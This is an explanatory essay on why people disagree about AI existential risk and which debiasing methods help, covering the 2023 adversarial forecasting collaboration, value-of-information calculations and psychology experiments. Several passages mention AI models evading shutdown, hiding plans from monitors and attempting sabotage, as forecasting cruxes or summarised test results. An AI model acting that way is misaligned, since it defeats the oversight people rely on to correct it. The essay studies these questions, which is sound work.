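In double crux, a technique that the Center for Applied Rationality developed for its workshops, two people each list the claims that their own view depends on. They then look for a shared crux, a claim that appears on both lists with opposite answers. Suppose a researcher puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and her colleague puts it at 2%. She believes that AI systems will learn to behave well only while someone is testing them, and would lower her estimate to 5% if she came to doubt this. He believes that tests will keep working, and would raise his estimate to 10% if he came to doubt that. They can then examine evidence about tests instead of arguing about catastrophe.

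The ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed in 2011, checks whether someone understands the other side. The researcher writes a case for low risk as if she believed it. Sceptics then read it alongside essays by real sceptics and try to pick out hers. She passes if they do no better than chance. For a rough version, she can ask one honest sceptical colleague whether they would sign her essay.

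Neither double crux nor the ideological Turing test has been studied much. The support for double crux comes mostly from people who have taught or used it. Passing the ideological Turing test shows that someone can reproduce an argument, but not that they have taken it seriously. The 2022 tournament included a similar contest in which participants predicted other people's forecasts, but its results could not show that good predictors held better beliefs.

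### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The largest adversarial collaboration on AI risk ran in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), and a version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The study brought together 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of this group.

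The study defined existential catastrophe more strictly than most. It counted only human extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive would not count.

Participants debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. They had to summarise each other's views and then suggest cruxes. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned outside experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

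| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Range among sceptics | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Range among the concerned | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which narrowed the gap by a fifth in percentage points. But both moves were small in odds. The concerned group's median odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end.

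Even these changes had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six credited the fast-growing response of governments and the public to AI after GPT-4's release. Only one of the six cited something like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Excluding one who corrected a typing error, five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. There was no control group that forecast for eight weeks without debating.

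### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible reasons for the disagreement.

The two groups seemed to understand each other's arguments. In a survey at the end, each participant listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists largely matched. As reasons for doubting the risk, both groups wrote that extinction would take many failures in a row, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. As reasons for concern, both wrote that progress is fast, that alignment is difficult, and that companies have reasons to hurry.

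This is decent evidence of understanding, but weaker than an ideological Turing test, because no judges tried to tell real supporters from opponents. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the concerned group's list began with the argument that survival requires many things to go right, and that the sceptics' version left it out. An estimate can change from 5% to 95% depending on whether catastrophe or survival requires a long chain of events, so the sceptics may have missed the argument that mattered most.

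Another possible explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of the risk. The table gives some median answers.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
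|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
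| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

The event in the last row has since happened, by almost any definition, and both groups had said in advance that it would hardly affect their estimates. Six other cruxes had no value to the median member of either group, including whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release. People often bring up economic growth when they argue about AI risk, and this result is a reason to stop expecting it to settle those arguments.

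The most informative crux for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Participants may have been deferring to those people, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that they would assume their trusted peers had learned something new. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not have changed their own estimates if the alignment researchers had halved theirs. No crux was among the top five for both groups, so two people looking for a double crux on AI risk will probably have to search for a long time.

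### Measuring what a crux is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the cruxes by "value of information", a measure of how much a person expects the answer to a crux to change her estimate. They illustrated it with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show an ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate would rise to 28% if it does and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these two estimates average 20%, so her answers are consistent.

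The size of a move from an old estimate to a new one can be written as

new × log(new / old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) / (1 − old))

with logarithms to base 10. This is the average amount by which the new estimate would beat the old one under the logarithmic score, if the new one is right. For Alice, the two moves are

- if it happens: 0.28 × log(1.4) + 0.72 × log(0.9) = 0.00797
- if it doesn't: 0.157 × log(0.785) + 0.843 × log(1.054) = 0.00266

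Weighting them by their probabilities gives the value of information:

0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266 = 0.0045

To interpret this number, Alice needs to compare it with the most she could learn. A perfect oracle would tell her whether the catastrophe will happen. Under the same formula, that answer is worth 0.217, so the crux is worth about 2% of an oracle, similar to the concerned group's best cruxes. Another participant, Eve, put the risk at 3% whether or not a cyberattack killed or injured at least 100 people, so that question was worth nothing to her.

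Because the formula uses logarithms, changes to small probabilities still count. A move from 15% to 18% counts about nine times as much as a move from 0.1% to 0.2%, whereas with squared differences it would count 900 times as much. When each move is expressed as a share of what an oracle would be worth, the move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts six times as much as the move from 15% to 18%. The sceptics' results therefore make sense only as shares.

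The researcher can apply the measure to her own predictions. She thought a developer was 36% likely to withdraw a model that had evaded its monitoring. Her estimate would rise from 20% to 33% if it did and fall to 12.5% if it didn't, so the prediction is worth 6% of the value of an oracle's answer. The median concerned participant's best crux was worth about 5%, and it was picked from more than 30 quick guesses, some of which would look good by luck. Hers is worth slightly more, so she should ask whether a withdrawal would really move her that far.

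### Why evidence may not bring people together

A high value of information means that a person would learn something, but two people can both learn a lot and still disagree as much as before. The odds of the researcher at 20% and her colleague at 2% differ twelvefold. They would still differ twelvefold after a withdrawal with no new law, because the two agree on that event's likelihood ratio.

The organisers therefore also measured how far each crux would reduce disagreement. The crux that would reduce it most was whether evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown. In their example, Blake, a sceptic, puts the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant, puts it at 22.9%. If evaluators report these abilities, Yael's estimate rises to 30.5% and Blake's barely moves, so the gap widens from 22.7 points to about 30. If they don't, Yael's estimate falls to 19.4%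 and the gap narrows to about 19 points.

Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%. Taking the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise gives 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues use, the reduction is 5%.

The crux would narrow the disagreement mostly by reassuring Yael if nothing happens. The group medians suggest that a positive finding could also narrow it, by raising the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1% while leaving the median concerned participant's at 25%. That would cut the gap in odds from 333-fold to 33-fold, but the sceptics thought there was only a 1% chance of a positive finding. They distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that a demonstration would move them, so it is worth agreeing now on what would count as one.

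Some cruxes would drive people further apart. Riley, a concerned participant, would lower their risk estimate from 30% to 15% if the alignment researchers named in the crux became much less worried, and raise it to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% in both cases. Neither expects the researchers to change their minds, so the gap would most likely widen.

Participants even disagreed about whether some evidence should raise or lower their estimates of the risk. Ten said that a year of world economic growth above 15% by 2070 would raise their estimate, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

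### Near agreement over a thousand years

The third explanation, that the groups had different expectations about the long run, had more support. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned group). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

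The disagreement shrinks as the question becomes broader and the period longer. In the table, "severe harm" means that AI causes extinction, halves the population or pushes average self-reported well-being below 4 out of 10.

| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 208 |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 47 |
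| Severe harm by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 6.5 |
| Severe harm within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.6 |

Most of the 208-fold gap is therefore about how bad the damage would be and how soon it would happen. But the last row deserves little weight as a forecast, because nobody has a record of forecasting over a thousand years. The sceptics' medians for the separate periods also add up to about 40%, while their median for the whole period is 30%. Medians don't have to add up, but a ten-point difference suggests that these estimates are loose guesses.

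The fourth explanation was a difference in worldview. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans. This is the choice between reference classes again, and two months of discussion did not settle it. The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with many steps. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether the group also trusts such arguments on other subjects. If they do so only for AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to.

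### Could bias account for a 200-fold gap?

Under Herd's model, two careful thinkers with the same evidence and opposite biases would differ about fivefold in odds (2.3 × 2.3). The sceptical and concerned groups ended at 0.12% and 20%, a 208-fold difference in odds. Removing a factor of 2.3 from each side would move them to about 0.3% and 10%, and their odds would still differ 39-fold.

The rest of the gap isn't necessarily honest disagreement. With the factor of 6.6 that Herd gives a typical thinker, opposite biases would produce a 44-fold gap, which would account for most of the difference. But his figures are partly guesses, and nobody measured which profile fits these participants. The organisers also picked people because they disagreed, so the gap is larger than it would be between two careful people chosen at random. The comparison also doesn't show which group is more biased, since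 one could be close to the truth and the other far from it.

### An hour in a lecture hall

Newcomers to the subject change their views much more easily. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience at Harvard University. Soares argued for 13 minutes that superhuman AI threatens humanity with extinction. Kestin, a physicist, then put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, 89 people chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded.

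The median answer rose from the range around 50% to the range around 70%. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, because most people did not change their answer. The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
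| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The decline among the experts depends on two people. The wider pattern fits the 2023 collaboration, whose participants had mostly heard the main arguments before. It also fits Field's survey, in which experts generally liked the short passages they read, especially one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but hardly changed their views.

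The event was not an adversarial collaboration. One author was the speaker, the audience had chosen to attend a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with him. Nobody checked whether the changes lasted. Confidence rose most among the newcomers, by 0.8 on a five-point scale after about an hour. Kestin and Soares take rising confidence as a sign of real learning, but a persuasive talk by a sceptic might also have raised confidence in the opposite view. It would help anyone whose estimate comes mostly from one talk or book to hear an equally good case from the other side before trusting that estimate.

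### What the method is good for

The 22 participants were a small sample and did not represent either AI experts or the public. The organisers wanted articulate people with strong opposing views, who may be the least likely to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 3% but has never thought hard about AI might move a great deal, so the study provides little evidence about how open most people are to persuasion. It is better suited to testing whether informed people on opposite sides come to agree if they have enough time and a moderator, and these 22 mostly did not. The Forecasting Research Institute wonders whether fewer, better-matched pairs meeting in person over a longer period would do better.

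A commenter on its summary went further and argued that if the case for AI risk cannot persuade people with excellent forecasting records, who have little to lose by changing their minds, the case is probably weak. That inference depends on how often such people would change their minds if the case were strong. Suppose they would keep their views 90% of the time if the case is weak and 70% of the time if it is strong. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3, so someone who started at 50% should become only 56% confident that the case is weak. Scholars in other adversarial collaborations rarely gave up their theories either, whichever side the data favoured. The same superforecasters had also badly underestimated AI progress, so their record is a poor guide on this subject.

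The best reason to work with an opponent is to get better questions. The researcher and her colleague could spend an hour agreeing on an event and a date, then writing down their estimates and what each would believe after five possible developments. They might find that they differ mainly about timing, as the two groups did, or that only one of them counts a permanent AI dictatorship as a catastrophe. They can also choose a neutral person to decide whether an event has happened.

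People who disagree about AI risk may discover that they already agree about what to do. Many of the sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One argued that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity call for the same policy response, because both are "too damn high".

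## What helps when the conclusion is frightening or flattering?

A researcher who cannot find a willing opponent has to look for flaws in her own estimate. On AI risk, she may dread what she finds, or her salary may depend on not finding it. Psychologists have tested ways to help people in that position, mostly on topics such as the death penalty, elections and football.

### Trying to be fair

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one that it doesn't. Each group thought the study that supported its view was better done. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested two ways to prevent this. One was to tell some participants to be "as objective and unbiased as possible" and to weigh the evidence like a fair judge or juror. Stafford reports in *How to overcome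 bias* (2017) that these participants were just as biased as those in the original experiment. Taber and Lodge's students were also biased despite similar instructions.

The instruction probably fails because most people think they are being fair already. It names a goal but gives them nothing to do differently.

### Considering the opposite

In a 1984 experiment by Lord and colleagues, some participants had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have made "the same high or low evaluations" if "exactly the same study produced results on the other side of the issue". These participants no longer favoured the study that agreed with them, and their views did not become more extreme. A second experiment, on how people test their first impressions of someone's personality, also found that this worked better than asking people to be fair. The two experiments had 150 participants in total.

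Suppose a researcher reads that an AI model tried to avoid being shut down in 12 of 100 test runs, and dismisses the test as contrived. She can check this reaction by considering the opposite, imagining that the same test had found no attempts. If she would have cited that result as good news, she can't consistently call the test contrived. A colleague who finds the 12 attempts alarming should ask whether he would have called the test too easy if it had found none.

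Participants in the 1979 study said that reading mixed evidence had made their views more extreme, but the researchers had only asked them how much they thought they had changed. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* notes that in later experiments people also reported becoming more extreme, but their actual views, if anything, moved closer together. So feeling that a paper has strengthened one's view is weak evidence that it has.

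Later tests of considering the opposite have had mixed results. *Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023), the most direct test, is a registered report that compared it with teaching people about bias and telling them about social norms. None of the three significantly reduced the tendency to rate agreeable evidence more highly, and only the message about norms made people choose less one-sided reading. Considering the opposite eliminated a bias in a small 1984 experiment, but its effect is probably smaller than that result suggested.

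The method has done better on less emotional questions. In *Designing to Debias*, Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues asked 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom to make decisions such as rating an employee's performance. An irrelevant starting number, such as last year's rating, pulled their answers towards it. Asking for two reasons why that number was inappropriate weakened the pull, though how much depended on the context. Training does not seem to turn the method into a general habit. In *‘Consider the Opposite’*, van Brussel, Timmermans and colleagues (2020) found no differences between training groups on new kinds of task.

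A personal stake can make people's predictions harder to change. In 2002, Keith Markman and Edward Hirt had people write about one team winning an upcoming college football game before predicting the result. The exercise changed the predictions of people who supported neither team, but fans still expected their own team to win.

Listing the weaknesses of one's own case has worked better for people with a stake. In an experiment published in 1997, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff had students play the two sides in a lawsuit over a road accident and predict what a judge would award. On average, the plaintiffs predicted about $22,000 more than the defendants. When the researchers described this bias and had students list the weaknesses of their own case, the gap fell to about $5,000, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. In a separate test,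 describing the bias without asking for the list had no effect. However, the students had held their side for less than an hour, and a safety researcher or an AI executive may have held theirs for ten years.

### When the evidence turns out to be false

People can keep believing a claim after the evidence for it is discredited, because they still remember the explanations they invented for it. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, had 366 people read about a study suggesting that firefighters who take risks are better at their job, then told them they had made the study up. Participants rated the link on a scale from 1 (cautious firefighters do better) to 7 (risk-takers do better). Their average rating rose from 4.26 to 5.55 after they read about the study, and fell only to 5.10 after the retraction.

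The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of four groups. One group wrote at least three arguments for the opposite conclusion (counter-explanation), one read three such arguments (counter-speech), one read a short text about the bias (awareness training), and a control group filled in an unrelated questionnaire. The table covers the 251 people whose views had not returned to where they started.

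| Group | Before the study | After the retraction | After the treatment | Share of the remaining shift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-explanation | 4.01 | 5.33 | 4.78 | 42% |
| Counter-speech | 3.99 | 5.40 | 3.87 | All, and slightly more |
| Awareness training | 3.97 | 5.32 | 4.73 | 44% |
| Control | 4.06 | 5.27 | 5.25 | 2% |

Counter-speech had a very large effect compared with the control group (d = 1.36), while counter-explanation (0.43) and awareness training (0.44) had medium effects. Siebert and Siebert suggest that some people lacked the motivation or ideas to come up with good objections themselves. But the counter-speech group may have ended near its starting point partly by luck. The arguments they read all opposed the false study, so stronger ones could have pushed them well past their original view.

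Few people have strong feelings about firefighters, and Siebert and Siebert warn that the results may not extend to topics people care about more. In an experiment with 3,001 people on social and political questions, participants were more likely to keep their first position than to change it, whether they read reasons for it, reasons against it or both.

When judging AI risk, it helps to seek out other people's objections as well as think of one's own. If a researcher raised her estimate of the risk because of a paper that its authors later withdrew, she should delete the paper from her notes and also read the best argument against its conclusion, written by someone who believes that argument.

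### Paying people to be right

American Democrats and Republicans give different answers to factual questions about politics, such as whether inflation rose under President Reagan. In 2015 John Bullock and colleagues offered some people small payments for correct answers, and the gap between the parties shrank by 55% to 60%. It shrank by about 80% when people could also earn money by admitting they didn't know. In the same year Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna offered $1 or $2 for each correct answer about the economy, which cut partisan bias by about half.

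In four experiments with 3,364 Americans, Steve Rathje and colleagues (2023) paid people to judge whether political headlines were true. The payments reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mainly because people became more willing to believe true news that suited the other party (d = 0.47). Paying them to spot headlines that their political allies would like made them less accurate.

Paying people can't teach them what inflation was in the 1980s, so most of the gap that the 2015 payments removed must have come from people who knew better but gave the answer that favoured their side, or who didn't know and guessed in its favour. The payments changed people's answers more than their beliefs. Rathje's results are harder to interpret, because judging a headline takes some thought and the money may have made people think harder.

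Paying people for accuracy does less to reduce bias in forecasts, where nobody knows the answer yet. In 2012 Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked American football fans to predict the winner of a game and promised them either $5 or $50 for a correct prediction. The fans offered $50 were still too optimistic about their own team.

Paying people for accuracy also fails when they don't know how to reach the right answer. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), in *Reducing the causal illusion*, asked 200 people to play doctors and treat 30 patients for an invented disease. About 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so it was useless. Participants then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, and some could earn up to £2, losing 2p for every point above zero. The bonus made no difference. In a repeat with 199 people, announcing it before the task didn't help either. Explaining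 how to judge cause and effect, by comparing patients who got the drug with patients who did not, did reduce the illusion that the drug worked in the conditions where that illusion was strong. An AI developer who credits a safety technique with a model's good behaviour likewise needs to compare the model with similar ones trained without the technique.

Estimating the risk from AI is more like predicting a football result than answering a question about past inflation. Incentives for accuracy would probably remove the posturing from people's public estimates but not the wishful thinking. A researcher can catch herself posturing by asking whether she would bet a month's salary on a claim she has just posted about next year's AI models.

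### Changing how the question feels

Research on managing emotions offers little evidence that calming down first helps frightened people think better, mostly because it has measured other things.

Cognitive reappraisal means thinking about a situation differently to change how it feels. In 2013 Eran Halperin and colleagues taught it to some members of a group of 39 Israelis, then showed the whole group a presentation about the conflict with the Palestinians that was meant to make them angry. Those who had learned it supported more conciliatory policies than those who had not. In a second experiment with 60 people, the difference was still there five months later. The experiments measured tolerance, so they do not show that the calmer people had more accurate beliefs about the conflict.

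PsyPost's *Why voters reject opposing facts* describes research by Kiil that does concern facts. Kiil asked people whether they habitually use reappraisal and compared their answers with how much they favoured political statements that suited their side. The habit was unrelated to this bias in one study and associated with slightly less bias in another. Kiil did not train anyone in reappraisal, so the results can't show whether learning it would help.

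Self-distancing means looking at one's situation as an outsider would. Ethan Kross and Igor Grossmann tested it in 2012, in two experiments with roughly 50 to 60 people each. In one, people with strong political views imagined the 2008 US election going against them. Those who pictured it from the viewpoint of someone living in Iceland gave less extreme opinions and were more willing to join a discussion group with the other side. They also reasoned in ways the researchers count as wise, such as admitting the limits of their knowledge, but none of these results show whether their opinions were right.

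In self-affirmation, people write about something they value, such as a friendship, so that an unwelcome fact threatens their self-respect less. Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Claude Steele reported in 2000 that this made people judge evidence on the death penalty less defensively. But *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* later reported little effect across several samples and outcomes, including factual beliefs, conspiracy beliefs and ratings of news sources.

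Another method, aimed at overconfidence rather than fear, is to explain step by step how a policy would work. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues found that people took more moderate political positions after trying this. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three pre-registered replications with 1,054 people in total, and none of the key effects reached statistical significance. Even if the method does make people's views more moderate, it may not make them more accurate.

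The best test of a debiasing technique's effect on forecasts concerns perspective-taking, which means imagining how the world looks to someone on the other side. Jason Rose and Olivia Aspiras reported in 2020 that it made voters less likely to predict a win for their own candidate. Another team repeated the test with 329 Americans the day before the 2020 presidential election, offering each $1 for a correct prediction. About 86% of Biden's supporters and 82% of Trump's expected their own candidate to win, and perspective-taking made no detectable difference. Any real effect was probably less than a third as large as the one Rose and Aspiras had found.

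Some participants in the second experiment also predicted what a supporter of the other candidate would say. Among Biden's supporters, 93% expected a Trump supporter to predict a Trump win, and 74% of Trump's supporters expected a Biden supporter to predict a Biden win. They recognized that hope affects other people's forecasts, but it then affected their own in the same way.

Calming down may help someone too anxious to read about AI get started. But if the danger is real, a technique that makes it feel smaller could also make her estimate of the risk less accurate.

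### Methods that rest mainly on argument

Steelmanning means building the strongest version of a view one rejects. Wolfe and Britt, in *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation*, asked 86 people to write essays for or against a proposal. Those told to research both sides included more material from the other side, which improved their essays but doesn't show that their beliefs improved. The lawsuit experiments are less encouraging. Students who wrote the best essay they could for the opposing side ended up slightly further apart in their predictions, though listing the weaknesses of their own case helped.

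People may find it easy to write a good argument for the other side without using it to test their own view. Someone who steelmans the case for low AI risk should therefore finish by writing down which steps in her own argument it weakens, and by how much. She should also compare her version with a real sceptic's, which may include a better argument she hadn't thought of.

Yudkowsky's "Leave a Line of Retreat" describes a technique for facing frightening conclusions, named after Sun Tzu's advice to leave a surrounded enemy a way out. Before asking whether a feared claim is true, a person imagines in detail that it is and works out what they would do. This separates the question of whether the claim is true from whether they could bear it. The idea is plausible, since people who see no way to live with a conclusion have a strong motive to reject it, but I know of no experiment that has measured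 its effect on accuracy.

Noticing an urge to avoid an argument helps. The sign may be irritation with an author, a sudden wish to check email, or a decision to finish a paper later. Some writers on rationality call a subject that provokes such feelings an "ugh field". The urge is a reason to examine the argument, but it doesn't show which way a person should move her estimate, because people also avoid bad or dull arguments. She can keep a list of the arguments she has put off and read one a week.

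There is better evidence that people stop thinking sooner when they like the answer. In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students test themselves for an invented enzyme deficiency with a strip of paper that never changed colour. Some believed that no change meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. The second group waited about half a minute longer before accepting the result, and about half of them repeated or checked the test, compared with about a fifth of the first group. Yudkowsky calls stopping early at a welcome answer motivated stopping, and searching on after an unwelcome one motivated continuation. The obvious remedy is to decide before starting how much to read, and to stop there whatever the answer.

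### A session for someone afraid that the risk is high

An engineer lies awake worrying about AI and has stopped reading about it. Her fear could bias her estimate in either direction.

She starts by estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe on three different days. She writes 2% after a good weekend, 5% on an ordinary day and 12% after a bad night. These are three distorted readings of one belief, so she takes the geometric mean of the odds:

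(0.0204 × 0.0526 × 0.1364)^(1/3) = 0.0527

She estimates the probability at 5%, then writes down what she would do if the true figure were 30%. She would keep her job, see her parents more often and offer to help a group that tests AI models. She finds the list unpleasant, but she could live with it.

She then asks a friend to choose two papers, one alarming and one reassuring, and gives herself 90 minutes. In the alarming paper, models hid their plans from a monitor in some test runs. She finds the scenario artificial and gives the paper a likelihood ratio of 1.2. In the reassuring paper, monitors caught nearly all attempts at sabotage, and she gives that paper a ratio of 0.5. Her odds become 0.0526 × 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.032, or a probability of about 3%.

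Now she considers the opposite. The reassuring paper also used invented scenarios, and she had not minded. If the alarming paper had found that models never hid anything, she would have accepted it. She judges the two papers equally strong and gives them ratios of 1.5 and 1/1.5, which returns her estimate to 5%. She stops when the 90 minutes are up, although she would like to keep reading until she feels better.

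### A session for someone whose career depends on its being high

A researcher works for a charity whose donors fear AI, and he puts the risk from AI at 30%. He begins by imagining that it is 1%. He could test software for hospitals or banks instead, and he has six months of savings. The worst part would be telling his colleagues, so he writes down what he would say.

Then he reconstructs how he reached 30%. Two years ago he was at 5%, and since then three studies have each doubled his odds:

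0.0526 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 0.421, or about 30%

He lists the weaknesses of his own case. Two of the studies tested the same model in the same scenario, so the second added almost no evidence. In the third, the researchers had told the model to pursue its goal at any cost. If it had behaved well anyway, he would have said this proved little, so he cuts the study's likelihood ratio from 2 to 1.2. His odds are now 0.0526 × 2 × 1.2 = 0.126, a probability of about 11%.

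The fall from 30% to 11% may be an overcorrection, because he looked only for reasons to lower the number and might enjoy seeing himself as unusually honest. So he spends the same amount of time reviewing alarming evidence he may have underrated and checking whether 5% was a sensible starting point. He also asks a friend outside the field to rate the three studies without knowing his figures. Until the friend has done so, he reports a range of 11% to 30%.

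An employee with shares in an AI company can follow the same steps in the other direction by listing the weaknesses in the case that her company's models are safe. Nobody has tested either session as a whole. Of the individual steps, listing weaknesses and using someone else's judgment have the best evidence.

### Changing the situation

It may be easier to avoid a motive than to correct for it. In an earlier version of the lawsuit experiment, published in 1995, Babcock and colleagues told some students which side they were on only after they had read the case. Of those pairs, 6% failed to settle, compared with 28% of pairs who knew their side from the start. Similarly, someone considering a job at an AI company or a safety charity can read the main arguments and write down an estimate of the risk before applying. If her estimate has changed a year later, she can ask which new evidence changed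 it.

Committing to standards in advance, as in pre-registration, works similarly. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) cites an experiment in which committing to criteria beforehand eliminated gender bias in a hiring task.

Disclosing an interest, the usual remedy when the motive already exists, can backfire. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had a better view of the jar. Advisers suggested about $16 on average when they earned more for accurate estimates, about $20 when they earned more for high estimates, and about $24 when they also had to disclose this incentive. The people they advised discounted the suggestions, but not by enough, and their estimates ended up higher than without disclosure. Cain and colleagues think that some advisers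 exaggerated to make up for the expected discount, and that disclosure made others feel free to mislead.

In 2014 Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein found that advisers who had to disclose conflicts of interest were more likely to avoid them when they could. A researcher with shares in an AI company should tell her readers about them, because readers need to know, but she shouldn't treat disclosure as a correction to her estimate. Selling the shares would do more to remove her financial motive for bias.

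Recusal means leaving a decision to someone else, as a judge does when a relative is a party to a case. An AI company could have people who own no shares in it decide whether a model is safe enough to release, while employees supply the evidence. This protects the decision from the employees' financial interests while still using what they know. Recusal helps less with private beliefs, because people still have to decide for themselves how worried to be.

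Bengio's October 2026 call for safety-minded staff to leave frontier AI companies goes further, because leaving would remove the salary, the shares and the daily company of colleagues who have chosen to stay. But the call is an argument about what people should do, and his account of his own motivated reasoning is one person's experience, so neither is evidence that employees' estimates are biased. Hubinger, for example, works at Anthropic and has given a high estimate.

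Leaving can also introduce new motives. Someone who resigns in public has committed herself to a view, and Hart and colleagues found that commitment tends to make people's reading more one-sided. Her next salary may come from donors who fear AI. Before she leaves, she can write down her estimate and her reasons, then do the same a year later. If her estimate has changed a lot but the evidence hasn't, her new job is probably affecting her judgment as much as the old one did.

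## How far should one trust other forecasters, human or AI?

After correcting for her own biases as best she can, a researcher can check her estimate against those of other people and of AI systems, the best of which now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people. How far she should adjust her estimate depends on how many separate sources of information those other estimates are based on.

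### What averaging removes

Suppose several people guess the year in which AI will first run a large company without human help. Each guess is typically four years off for personal reasons, such as which articles the person happened to read. It is also typically three years off for a reason everyone shares, such as a misleading chart they have all seen. Averaging the guesses of *n* people shrinks the personal errors, because some people guess too early and others too late, but it leaves the shared error alone:

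typical error = √(3² + 4² / *n*)

One person's forecast is off by five years, the average of four people's forecasts by 3.6 years, and the average of a hundred by just over three. Adding a million more people would not bring the error of the average below three years.

In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), 119 researchers predicted the results of a large experiment on reactions to angry men and women at work. The typical researcher's squared error was 0.09, while that of the group's average prediction was 0.02. But most of the researchers expected more bias against women than the experiment found, and averaging could not correct that shared mistake.

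Ferreiro, Deroy and Bahrami (2023), in *Compromising improves forecasting*, reanalysed the predictions of 3,067 Good Judgment Project volunteers in 88 teams. Averaging a team's predictions gave a lower error than its members had individually, however far away the deadline was. They also cite an estimate by Ville Satopää and colleagues that about half the gain from forecasters working together came from less random noise, a quarter from less bias and a quarter from better information.

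Errors that forecasters share matter a great deal for AI. Todd found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts all expected slower progress than has happened, so averaging the three groups' forecasts would also have underestimated it.

### When people hear each other's answers

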